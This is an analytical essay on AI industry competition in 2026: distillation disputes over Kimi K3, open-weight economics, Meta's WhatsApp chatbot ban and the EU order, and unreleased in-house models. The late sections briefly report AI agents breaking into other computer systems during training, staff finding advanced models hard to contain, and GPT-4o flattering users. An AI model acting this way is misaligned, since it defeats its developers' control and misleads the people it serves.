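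*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a simpler defence from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He said that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5. But Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, which can take only weeks, or the answers of earlier Claude models. The 1 July date is also doubtful, because Raschka's lag for Ergo implies that Fable 5 was publicly available by 9 June.

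Several AI experts called the White House's accusations reckless and said that copyright does not protect a model's outputs. They may be right about copyright, but Anthropic complained that Moonshot had broken its terms of service and its ban on customers in China. Distillation also weakens a leader's advantage just as much whether or not it counts as theft.

### How much distillation explains

Moonshot probably collected answers from Claude on a large scale. Anthropic says that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it made the accusation months before K3's success. But outsiders cannot check the data. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and supports export controls, citing distillation as a reason for them.

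It is much less clear how much the answers contributed. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use much less data to teach a model to carry out tasks. Interconnects concludes from K3's quality that distillation contributed little at most. The agencies' phrase "critical core" implies the opposite, and neither side has published a measurement.

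One could measure the effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with a competitor's answers and one without, but only the developers can do this at K3's scale. K3.1 Pro offers a weaker test. 佘 reports that Chinese developers released no new flagship models for about two months after K3, while Anthropic was strengthening its defences. Many people, according to 佘, took this pause as proof that the developers depended on distillation. K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. 佘 considers it the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation.

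K3.1 Pro refutes the strongest version of that claim, that better defences would have stopped progress altogether. But Moonshot could still have used American models' answers, collected either before the defences improved or by getting past the new ones. OpenAI says the campaign it describes began in early July, which is too late to have contributed much to K3 but early enough to have contributed to K3.1 Pro.

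K3.1 Pro gained most in programming and tool use, the skills that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted. Ordinary reinforcement learning would produce much the same pattern, because a computer can check whether a program works, so these gains don't show whether distillation is essential either. If open-weight models were still only three months behind after a year of effective defences against distillation, that would be much better evidence that it is not essential.

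Distillation also happens in the other direction. The American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to post-train its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Thinking Machines needed no fraudulent accounts, since anyone can download K2.5. A developer that publishes its weights voluntarily gives up the advantage of controlling access to its model's answers.

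### Can developers stop the leak?

Anthropic says it looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks accounts more strictly and shares information with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A developer that stopped selling access would end the leak, but it would lose the revenue.

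The government's help may not change much. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese developers. Just Security published a proposal to use existing legal powers in stages. American courts and agencies can do little to a company in Beijing that doesn't need American investors or customers, though they could make it harder for Moonshot to sell in the United States.

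Technical change may protect the leaders better than the law does. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that copying a model's answers used to be enough, but the most valuable material is now the environments in which developers train models to carry out long tasks. Customers never see these environments, so they are easier to keep secret than answers. If this is right, exclusive technology could become a stronger advantage than it was in GPT-4's time.

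Even perfect distillation would leave the leader ahead for some time, because a follower that depends on distillation cannot start collecting a model's answers until the leader releases that model.

### Who pays for open release

Publishing a model's weights makes it easy for others to sell the same model, so the developer needs another reason to pay for its development. Interconnects finds that very few companies have a financial reason to do so. Nvidia is the clearest exception, because companies that build on open-weight models buy more of its chips. Meta, whose Llama models were once the leading open-weight models, has since turned towards closed ones.

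Chinese developers had more practical motives at first. They needed attention, users and feedback, especially from programmers in Silicon Valley, and a good free model brought all three without a sales force. Because they are short of chips, they probably also give up less by releasing their models openly. When Moonshot could not accept new subscribers, it lost little by letting other companies serve them.

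That motive weakens as a developer gains paying customers, and Moonshot has already begun to protect its sales. K3's licence requires any company with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. When the weights came out, seven companies offered K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

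The licence therefore restores some of the control that Hymer's owner of know-how has by choosing who may use a technology. Other hosts will be less able to undercut Moonshot than they were to undercut DeepSeek on its models, so any advantage Moonshot has will last longer. Although K3 is still open-weight, competition between its hosts will not necessarily bring the price down to the cost of running it.

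Developers can also fund open models through subscriptions. Moonshot and Z.ai both sell programming plans that remain popular even though customers could run the models themselves, because most people prefer a cheap service to managing their own servers. It is not yet clear whether these plans can cover the rising annual cost of training runs.

China's government currently supports open-source AI. In July, the week Moonshot launched K3, Xi Jinping publicly committed the country's AI industry to open-source development and to spreading the technology worldwide. Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, then announced that it would release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. The government could also end open release, for example if it comes to see powerful models as dangerous. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that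 Anthropic already considers GLM-5.3 a rival to its Claude Mythos at hacking.

### If Chinese models became unavailable

If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, models that people have already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind. Without a better successor, K3.1 Pro would be about fifteen months behind by December 2027. Chinese companies could still sell access to new closed models, but Airbnb and other customers that insist on keeping data on American infrastructure might not buy it.

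American buyers would at first lose about three months, since in early December Ergo was 177 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 93. The later effect would depend on whether Amazon or Nvidia kept investing in open-weight models without Chinese competition. Money and chips alone are evidently not enough to produce a model like K3, since Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot but its best open-weight model was nearly twice as far behind.

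American law could have a similar effect within the United States. According to Interconnects, which cites reporting by Axios, the government considered several measures in 2025. One would have put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Another would have made American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. The government could enforce such rules against cloud companies and large businesses, but it could hardly remove files that people have already copied.

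A ban would protect American developers from some of their cheapest competitors without the developers having to agree on anything among themselves. Like the export controls on chips, it would be a legal barrier to entry, but it would restrict what competitors can sell rather than what they can buy. Because it would apply only in the United States, a company in Brazil or India could still run K3.1 Pro, so closed developers would have to keep their prices competitive there while charging more at home.

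Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues that open-weight models slow AI development because they reduce the profits that pay for the next closed model. Interconnects accepts the argument but welcomes the result, since slower progress at the frontier would give others time to adapt and leave less power concentrated in a few companies. Anthropic's high margin in the first half of 2026 shows little sign that open-weight models are reducing its profits, but K3 came out two weeks after that period ended.

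## Meta and WhatsApp: what control of distribution is worth

Meta is a test of whether users, computing power and money are enough to lead in AI. It owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and WhatsApp alone has more than three billion users. In 2025 it spent about $72 billion on data centres and other equipment, and it also offered researchers some of the highest pay in the industry. By December 2026 it had good models, but not the best. It had also tried to keep competing chatbots off WhatsApp, which was the clearest attempt so far to use control of distribution against other AI developers. European regulators had made Meta let those chatbots back in.

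### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta gave researchers its first Llama model in February 2023, and from that July it let most companies use Llama weights for free. It came closest to the leaders in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. The version Meta had entered in a public leaderboard also differed from the one people could download.

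Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

The new unit released its first model on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the deal with Scale AI. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes a reasoning model that can use software tools and coordinate several agents. Unlike Llama, it was closed. Meta updated the model in July, and by September it was comparing version 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Meta chose the competitors for its own chart, and that choice is better evidence of what it is aiming at than of how close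 it has come.

Meta returned to releasing downloadable weights on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, whereas Kimi K3 needs about twenty H100 chips. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

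Muse Spark Open was only briefly the best American open-weight model. By early December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it in Raschka's comparison, and even Ergo was well behind the best closed models.

Meta's spending therefore let it recover quickly from Llama 4, but didn't put it in the lead. Meta is only one company, and poor management could explain Llama 4's problems as well as anything else. But Anthropic reached the top without a distribution network of its own, so a large network seems neither necessary nor sufficient for building the best model.

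WhatsApp also doesn't suit every kind of customer. Businesses often buy AI models through cloud platforms, and Meta has no large cloud business. It offered the weights of Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell their own models.

### The WhatsApp terms

Meta's strongest distribution channel is to consumers. In March 2025 it pre-installed its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp. That July, the Italian Competition Authority began investigating whether Meta was imposing the assistant on people who had not asked for it.

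Other chatbots could reach the same people through the WhatsApp Business API, which lets a company connect its own software to WhatsApp. OpenAI used it to let people message ChatGPT. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the API's terms. The new terms, as quoted by 9to5Mac, prohibited "AI Providers" from using the API to offer chatbots and let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which technologies counted. The ban covered only general-purpose assistants, so a shop could still use an AI model to answer its customers. Existing services had until 15 January 2026, after which Meta AI would be the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

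| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Italy extends its investigation to the new terms |
| 4 December 2025 | The European Commission opens a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA) |
| 24 December 2025 | Italy orders Meta to suspend the terms |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect elsewhere |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta its preliminary objections |
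| 4 March 2026 | Meta replaces the ban in Europe with a fee |
| April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee and takes over the Italian part of the case |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the EU's General Court |

Both authorities acted before they had finished investigating because they thought a final ruling might come too late. The Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025) found that Meta's conduct could do "serious and irreparable harm" while the case was still open. According to a timeline by the software company Visito AI, Meta stopped applying the ban to Italian phone numbers in January, and to Brazilian ones after Brazil's competition regulator also ordered a suspension. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reports that Italy closed its case in June because it no longer had jurisdiction.

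The Commission's order matters more because it covers the whole EEA. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta must admit competing assistants to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover, or about $20 billion. According to PPC Land, the Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chip designer Broadcom in 2019.

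ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in July, about six months after leaving, according to Europa Press' *ChatGPT vuelve a estar disponible dentro de WhatsApp* (2026). PCWPlus' *Visszatért a ChatGPT a WhatsAppra Magyarországon is* reports that people in EEA countries can use it without a ChatGPT account. The main investigation continues, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it.

### Meta's defence

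Meta first argued that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", as Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) reports. This is believable, because people send far more messages to a chatbot than to a business delivering a parcel. But Meta could have charged for the extra traffic from the start instead of banning it, and its own assistant also produces a lot of messages on WhatsApp.

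The fee Meta introduced in March didn't settle the dispute. The European Commission took the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban (*Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). Meta charged for each message. Such a fee suits a shop better than a chatbot, and it can exclude a competitor without a ban. If the fee is 5 cents and a user gets ten answers a day, the developer owes Meta $15 a month for that user. That is three-quarters of the price of a $20 subscription, and most chatbot users pay nothing.

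ChatGPT stayed off WhatsApp while the fee applied, which is consistent with the Commission's view, but it also didn't return after Meta suspended the fee in May. OpenAI may have been waiting for a better ruling, but Meta had offered only one free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, and few companies would relaunch a service for so short a period.

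Meta's second argument is better. The company called the order regulatory overreach that lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. OpenAI can afford to pay. According to Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform*, Meta has charged all businesses since 1 October 2026 for each service message, the kind a company sends in reply to a customer. The Commission's order guarantees assistants free service messages for up to three years, so ChatGPT in Europe may now get better terms than an ordinary shop.

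But a fee that applies to everyone can still favour Meta AI. OpenAI loses money when it pays Meta 5 cents to deliver a ChatGPT answer, while the same fee on Meta AI's answers would only move money within Meta. For the two assistants to compete on equal terms, the fee would need to stay close to the real cost of carrying a message.

In the full text of its decision, published in October, the Commission rejects both the technical argument and the claim that the fee restored meaningful access. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it also rejects a third argument, that competitors don't need WhatsApp. The third argument matters most for judging how much control of distribution is worth.

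### Do competitors need WhatsApp?

The law firm Steptoe expects the main case to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to competing assistants or merely attractive. So far, the Commission has only had to show an infringement "at first sight". Steptoe also points out that in 2001 a court suspended a similar order within months.

A more recent judgment may make the Commission's task easier. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about Google's Android Auto that a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for others to use, even if competitors could survive without it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that the WhatsApp interface is exactly this kind of platform. If so, Meta could lose even if its competitors don't strictly need WhatsApp, so a ruling against Meta would be weak evidence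 of how valuable WhatsApp is.

Judging by the available numbers, ChatGPT could manage without WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) reports that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. At the time, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, according to BGR's *50M People Use ChatGPT On WhatsApp*. The first figure is about 7% of the second, and the true share was probably smaller, because OpenAI seems to have counted everyone who had ever tried the service on WhatsApp.

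A start-up without a well-known app has more to lose from such a ban than OpenAI does. OpenAI could ask its WhatsApp users to install ChatGPT, which most of them already knew by name, but a new company may have no other cheap way to reach people. The ban would probably have done the least damage to Meta's strongest competitor and the most to companies that posed little threat yet. This supports the Commission's concern about new entrants better than it supports the idea that Meta could have displaced ChatGPT.

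Tied pubs protected British brewers from competition more than WhatsApp protects Meta's AI assistant. A drinker who wanted a rival brewer's beer had to go to another pub, whereas a WhatsApp user only has to open another app on the same phone. WhatsApp is hard to leave because people's friends use it, but they can keep messaging there and still ask ChatGPT their questions.

### Do defaults move users?

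Meta AI gained a very large audience from its placement in Meta's apps. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that it had a billion monthly users across them. But such a total includes anyone who taps an assistant in a search bar once a month, so it can't be compared with ChatGPT's weekly users, most of whom sought out ChatGPT.

There is little sign that the placement drew people away from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, just before Meta AI appeared in WhatsApp in Italy, and more than 700 million by that autumn. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT might have grown faster without Meta AI. A better test would compare the change in ChatGPT use after July 2026 in EEA countries, where it returned to WhatsApp, with the change in similar countries where it did not. OpenAI has the data, but nobody seems to have published this comparison.

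There is better evidence for web search. In 2025, Hunt Allcott and four other economists published a field experiment on American desktop users. When they made Google users actively choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, but when they changed the default to Bing, many users never changed it back. About a third of the users they paid to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it afterwards. Defaults matter in search, partly because people don't bother to change them and partly because they have never tried the alternative.

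These results may not carry over to chatbots. A browser sends whatever we type in the address bar to the default search engine, including questions we would otherwise have asked elsewhere. Meta AI's place in WhatsApp doesn't redirect questions that people type into ChatGPT. A voice assistant on a phone is more like the address bar, so Google's and Apple's positions may be stronger than Meta's.

### Google and Apple

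In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and its Gemini app. Google can still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it can't require the phone maker to leave out ChatGPT. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government filed its own appeal soon afterwards.

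Mehta refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, partly because chatbots had already brought new competition to search. Google's defaults had protected it from other search engines for years, but they didn't stop hundreds of millions of people from adopting ChatGPT. A default apparently protects a company much better against similar products than against a new kind of product.

The same month that Google appealed, it and Apple announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind a new version of Siri, would be based on Gemini. Apple had the phones but lacked a good enough model. According to press reports, it agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year. In search, Google pays Apple instead, and in 2022 it paid about $20 billion to be the default search engine on Apple's devices.

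The two payments are for different things, so they do not show that a good model is now worth more than distribution. Google pays Apple for search users to whom it can show advertising, whereas Apple pays Google for a component and keeps its customers. The price of Gemini also seems low for something so important to Apple, probably because Apple could have bought a model from OpenAI or Anthropic instead. A company that controls distribution can therefore do well without its own frontier model, as long as several developers compete to supply one.

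### Do more users make better models?

Distribution could also help a developer indirectly if more users provide more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. The Italian authority had this feedback loop in mind when it wrote of "unrepeatable" opportunities to train AI models, and Narechania and Sitaraman give it as one reason to expect monopoly.

How much such a loop matters depends on how strong each step is. Suppose 1% more users provide a% more useful data, 1% more data improve the model by b%, and a 1% better model attracts c% more users. One trip round the loop turns 1% more users into a further g = a × b × c per cent, and the total effect is

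1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

With a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 2, g is 0.2, and a company that starts with 10% more users than a competitor ends up with 12.5% more. The lead grows without limit only if g reaches 1, which in this example would require c to be 10. The value of b is roughly that in the 2020 scaling laws for ordinary training text, where doubling the data cut the prediction error by about 7%, but nobody has measured a, b or c for user data.

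Goldstein and Salib argue that reinforcement learning has made user data much less important. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training on more human text. Now they build virtual environments in which a model attempts hard problems and a program checks the answers. Building these environments requires engineers, not users. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect b in the formula to be small.

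Nathan Lambert expects almost the opposite from the same change. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that reinforcement learning makes distribution more important, because developers want to train on the real work people do with tools such as Claude Code. A developer could then reward the model directly for satisfying users. He thinks this is the first technical area in which closed developers could clearly dominate open-weight ones.

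The two views conflict less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib are right about problems a computer can mark, such as mathematics exercises. Lambert's argument concerns work where success is harder to define, such as writing code that a programmer will keep. Both views are forecasts, and Lambert himself finds it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead by mid-2026.

Cursor has published one of the few measurements of how much training on user data improves a model. Its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit handled more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor reported that after it trained the model on which suggestions users accepted, the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mainly learned to withhold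 suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful to a programmer but isn't a large gain in ability. Cursor didn't report how much worse the result would have been with a tenth of the users, which we would need to know to judge a large company's advantage over a small one.

User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. OpenAI said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People often rate an answer highly because it is pleasant, and collecting ratings from a billion users doesn't correct that bias.

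Meta's audience may be less useful for training than its size suggests. WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so Meta can't train on them, and casual questions to Meta AI rarely have an outcome that anyone can check. Programmers provide better feedback, because their code either works or fails. Meta seems to have noticed this, since it credits part of the improvement in Muse Spark 1.3 to months of use of its programming tool Muse Code and its developer interface. Meta entered the market for developer tools late, and its three billion WhatsApp users gave it little help there.

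## Models that OpenAI and Anthropic keep in-house

OpenAI and Anthropic both have models that no customer can use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that these are far more powerful than the public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Hymer asked why a firm uses its know-how itself instead of licensing it. With these models, the two companies don't sell the product either. The public lag of about three months therefore probably understates their technical lead. If the unreleased models also speed up research, that lead could last longer than one based on a secret method.

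### Licensing, selling access or keeping the model

A developer can publish a model's weights, as Moonshot does, or license them to selected companies that run the model themselves. It can also keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or reserve the model for its own staff.

Hymer's manufacturers had a similar choice abroad between licensing a local firm, exporting and building a factory. An AI developer exports when a customer in Lyon uses its model on a server in Virginia, which costs little more than serving a customer in Virginia. It needs servers in France mainly if customers or the law require data to stay there. It then has to put a copy of the model's weights in France, and it will want to control the data center or trust whoever does.

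Selling access avoids much of the difficulty that Buckley and Casson saw in selling know-how, because a customer can test a model without learning how the developer made it. It also reduces the loss that arises when an owner and a single licensee each add a margin. Many software companies buy access and resell it in their products, and competition between them should keep their margins low. A developer can therefore earn a lot from a model without licensing the weights, so it must have another reason for refusing to sell even access.

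### Monopoly, copying or safety

In the structural explanation, a firm keeps its know-how in-house because it earns more as a monopolist than it would by licensing that know-how to a competitor. If Anthropic licensed the weights of its best model to Meta, it would lose customers to Meta, and the two would struggle to agree on a fee that covered the loss.

The transaction-cost explanation for keeping models in-house is that know-how is too easy to copy. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 21 minutes. A dishonest licensee could keep a copy, and no court could ensure that every copy was deleted. A model's answers also reveal some know-how, since a competitor can train on them.

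Safety is a third possible motive. A developer may fear that customers will use a model to attack computer systems, or that the model itself will act against instructions. All three motives lead a developer to keep its weights closed, but they lead to different behaviour in other situations.

| Situation | Monopoly motive | Copying motive | Safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware stops a licensee from copying the weights | still refuses to license competitors | licenses them for a fee | licenses only if the licensee has good safeguards |
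| A competitor releases an equally good model | releases its own to keep customers | has less to protect, so releases | may still hold back |
| The company's own staff want to use the model | lets them use it freely | guards the weights but allows wide use | restricts or pauses use |

The evidence on the monopoly and copying motives is mixed. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their clouds, although both make competing models. A company mainly trying to keep competitors away from its customers would avoid this, so the arrangement fits the copying motive better. But Anthropic also needs their chips, so it may have had little choice.

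Both companies conceal their methods more carefully than their results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Yet both companies have published how well their models predict text. Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, twelve days after OpenAI released its own, and noted that developers rarely share such data. A competitor can use these curves to see how far ahead the companies are, but not to learn which methods they used.

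Anthropic's explanation for the redactions fits all three motives. Slowing competitors protects profits, and a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast would also not want to speed them up.

### The stated reasons

Mills reports that safety is the main reason the companies have not released their in-house models. Researchers have not found a technical way to control the most advanced models, and in some internal tests staff have found them difficult or impossible to contain. Some employees think the problem is solvable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently.

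OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Mills' sources are anonymous, and many want their employers to be more cautious, but their accounts are broadly consistent with both companies' statements.

Withholding a model is also expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month. If a stronger model would raise sales by a fifth, each month of delay would cost about $1.1 billion in revenue. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, so they apparently expect commercial pressure to favour release. Monopoly profit alone is therefore a weak explanation for keeping a finished model off the market, unless the company can earn more by using the model than by selling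 it.

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 supports the safety motive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents had broken into other computer systems. On 7 August it found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it moved work on Astra into more secure research environments. These measures restricted OpenAI's own researchers, which a company interested only in monopoly would have no reason to do. Tighter security also protects the weights from theft, so the August measures fit the copying motive too. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra by October, so OpenAI delayed that release by at most a few months.

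### What the public lag leaves out

Results in mathematics partly show how powerful the unreleased models are. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove results on hundreds of problems.

The research lead is the public lag plus the time the leader has held back its model, minus the time the follower has held back its own. Suppose the public lag is three months, Anthropic has had a stronger model in-house for four months, and Moonshot has had one for one month. The research lead is then 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. The four months and the one month are invented, since neither company publishes these figures. Moonshot's is probably small, because a company trying to attract users with open releases has little reason to wait.

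Customers do not pay for a model they cannot use, so a research lead brings in no revenue by itself. It becomes an advantage in Hymer's sense when the company uses the unreleased model to make something it can sell, and the most valuable of these products may be the next model.

### How much research the models do

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, complete research work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

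These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. As agents improved, researchers may have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would exaggerate the progress. For similar figures up to July, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

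A success rate also doesn't measure how much faster research becomes. If a project consisted entirely of equally long tasks and agents instantly completed 46% of them, the staff would finish 1 / (1 − 0.46) = 1.85 times as fast. They would save less time if they had to check the agents' work, and none while they waited for an experiment to finish.

METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the overall effect. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and it tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR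 includes other developers' models.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum page that has been running since 2024, offers another explanation. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first change, so the second may simply be large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later.

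METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. The two explanations have different implications for Hymer's theory. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI had a valuable method for about a year before its competitor got the same benefit, much as it had with GPT-4. If METR is right about the months since, Anthropic has an advantage it can use to gain others.

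### OpenAI's pretraining record

Progress at OpenAI also seems to have accelerated, but the evidence is different. The company measured log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to the token that actually comes next. Lower values mean better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

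Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's record. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes less than one at the new.

OpenAI published values for only 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code, and the fit leaves out its internal model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. He also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the break could be an artefact of measurement. GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 by this measure, which leaves out reinforcement learning, the source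 of most of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better prediction doesn't raise every model's test scores equally. The published record also cannot show whether AI caused the improvement. gw attributes it to two years of ordinary research and a backlog of compute, and notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the March model in much the same way. That explanation is simpler, and the record doesn't rule it out.

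### Can the lead compound?

If AI does speed up research, each improvement could help produce the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this process into three stages: better models supply more research labour, that labour increases the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Developers need compute throughout, both to run their agents and to test the agents' ideas.

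Suppose a model that is 10% better provides 20% more research labour, and research effort equals √(L × C), where L is labour and C is compute for experiments. With the same compute, effort rises by 9.5%. If each 1% of extra effort makes the next model 0.8% better, the second improvement is 7.6% and later ones shrink toward zero. If each 1% makes the next model 1.2% better, the second improvement is 11.4% and progress accelerates. Nobody has measured these numbers well enough to say which case applies.

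Limited compute could stop the process even if agents became excellent researchers. In the most pessimistic version, effort equals the smaller of labour (L) and compute (C), so extra labour adds nothing once experiments are using all the chips. Davidson thinks METR's findings are evidence against this version, because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. He still finds it plausible that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. OpenAI also says compute may become a more important constraint as agents remove others.

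Methods that work only at large scale would strengthen this limit, since a company with a fixed number of chips could not discover them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small. He reasons that if companies compare methods every few months, they do so at nearly the same scale, so little of their measured progress comes from larger training runs. He is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

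Research may also become harder as companies use up the easy ideas. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no obvious obstacle over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

Safety measures have so far slowed research less than one might expect. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59%. Most of those chips went to other models, and by OpenAI's figures total chip use fell by only about 2%.

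### Who gets the automated researchers?

Many companies can use the same models for automated research, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their public models. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. An outsider would have to pay those prices. If OpenAI's serving costs are about 15% of the list price, as Anthropic's were, $7,000 of use costs OpenAI about $1,050. This is a considerable cost advantage, but automated research becomes exclusive to a developer only when it keeps the best model in-house.

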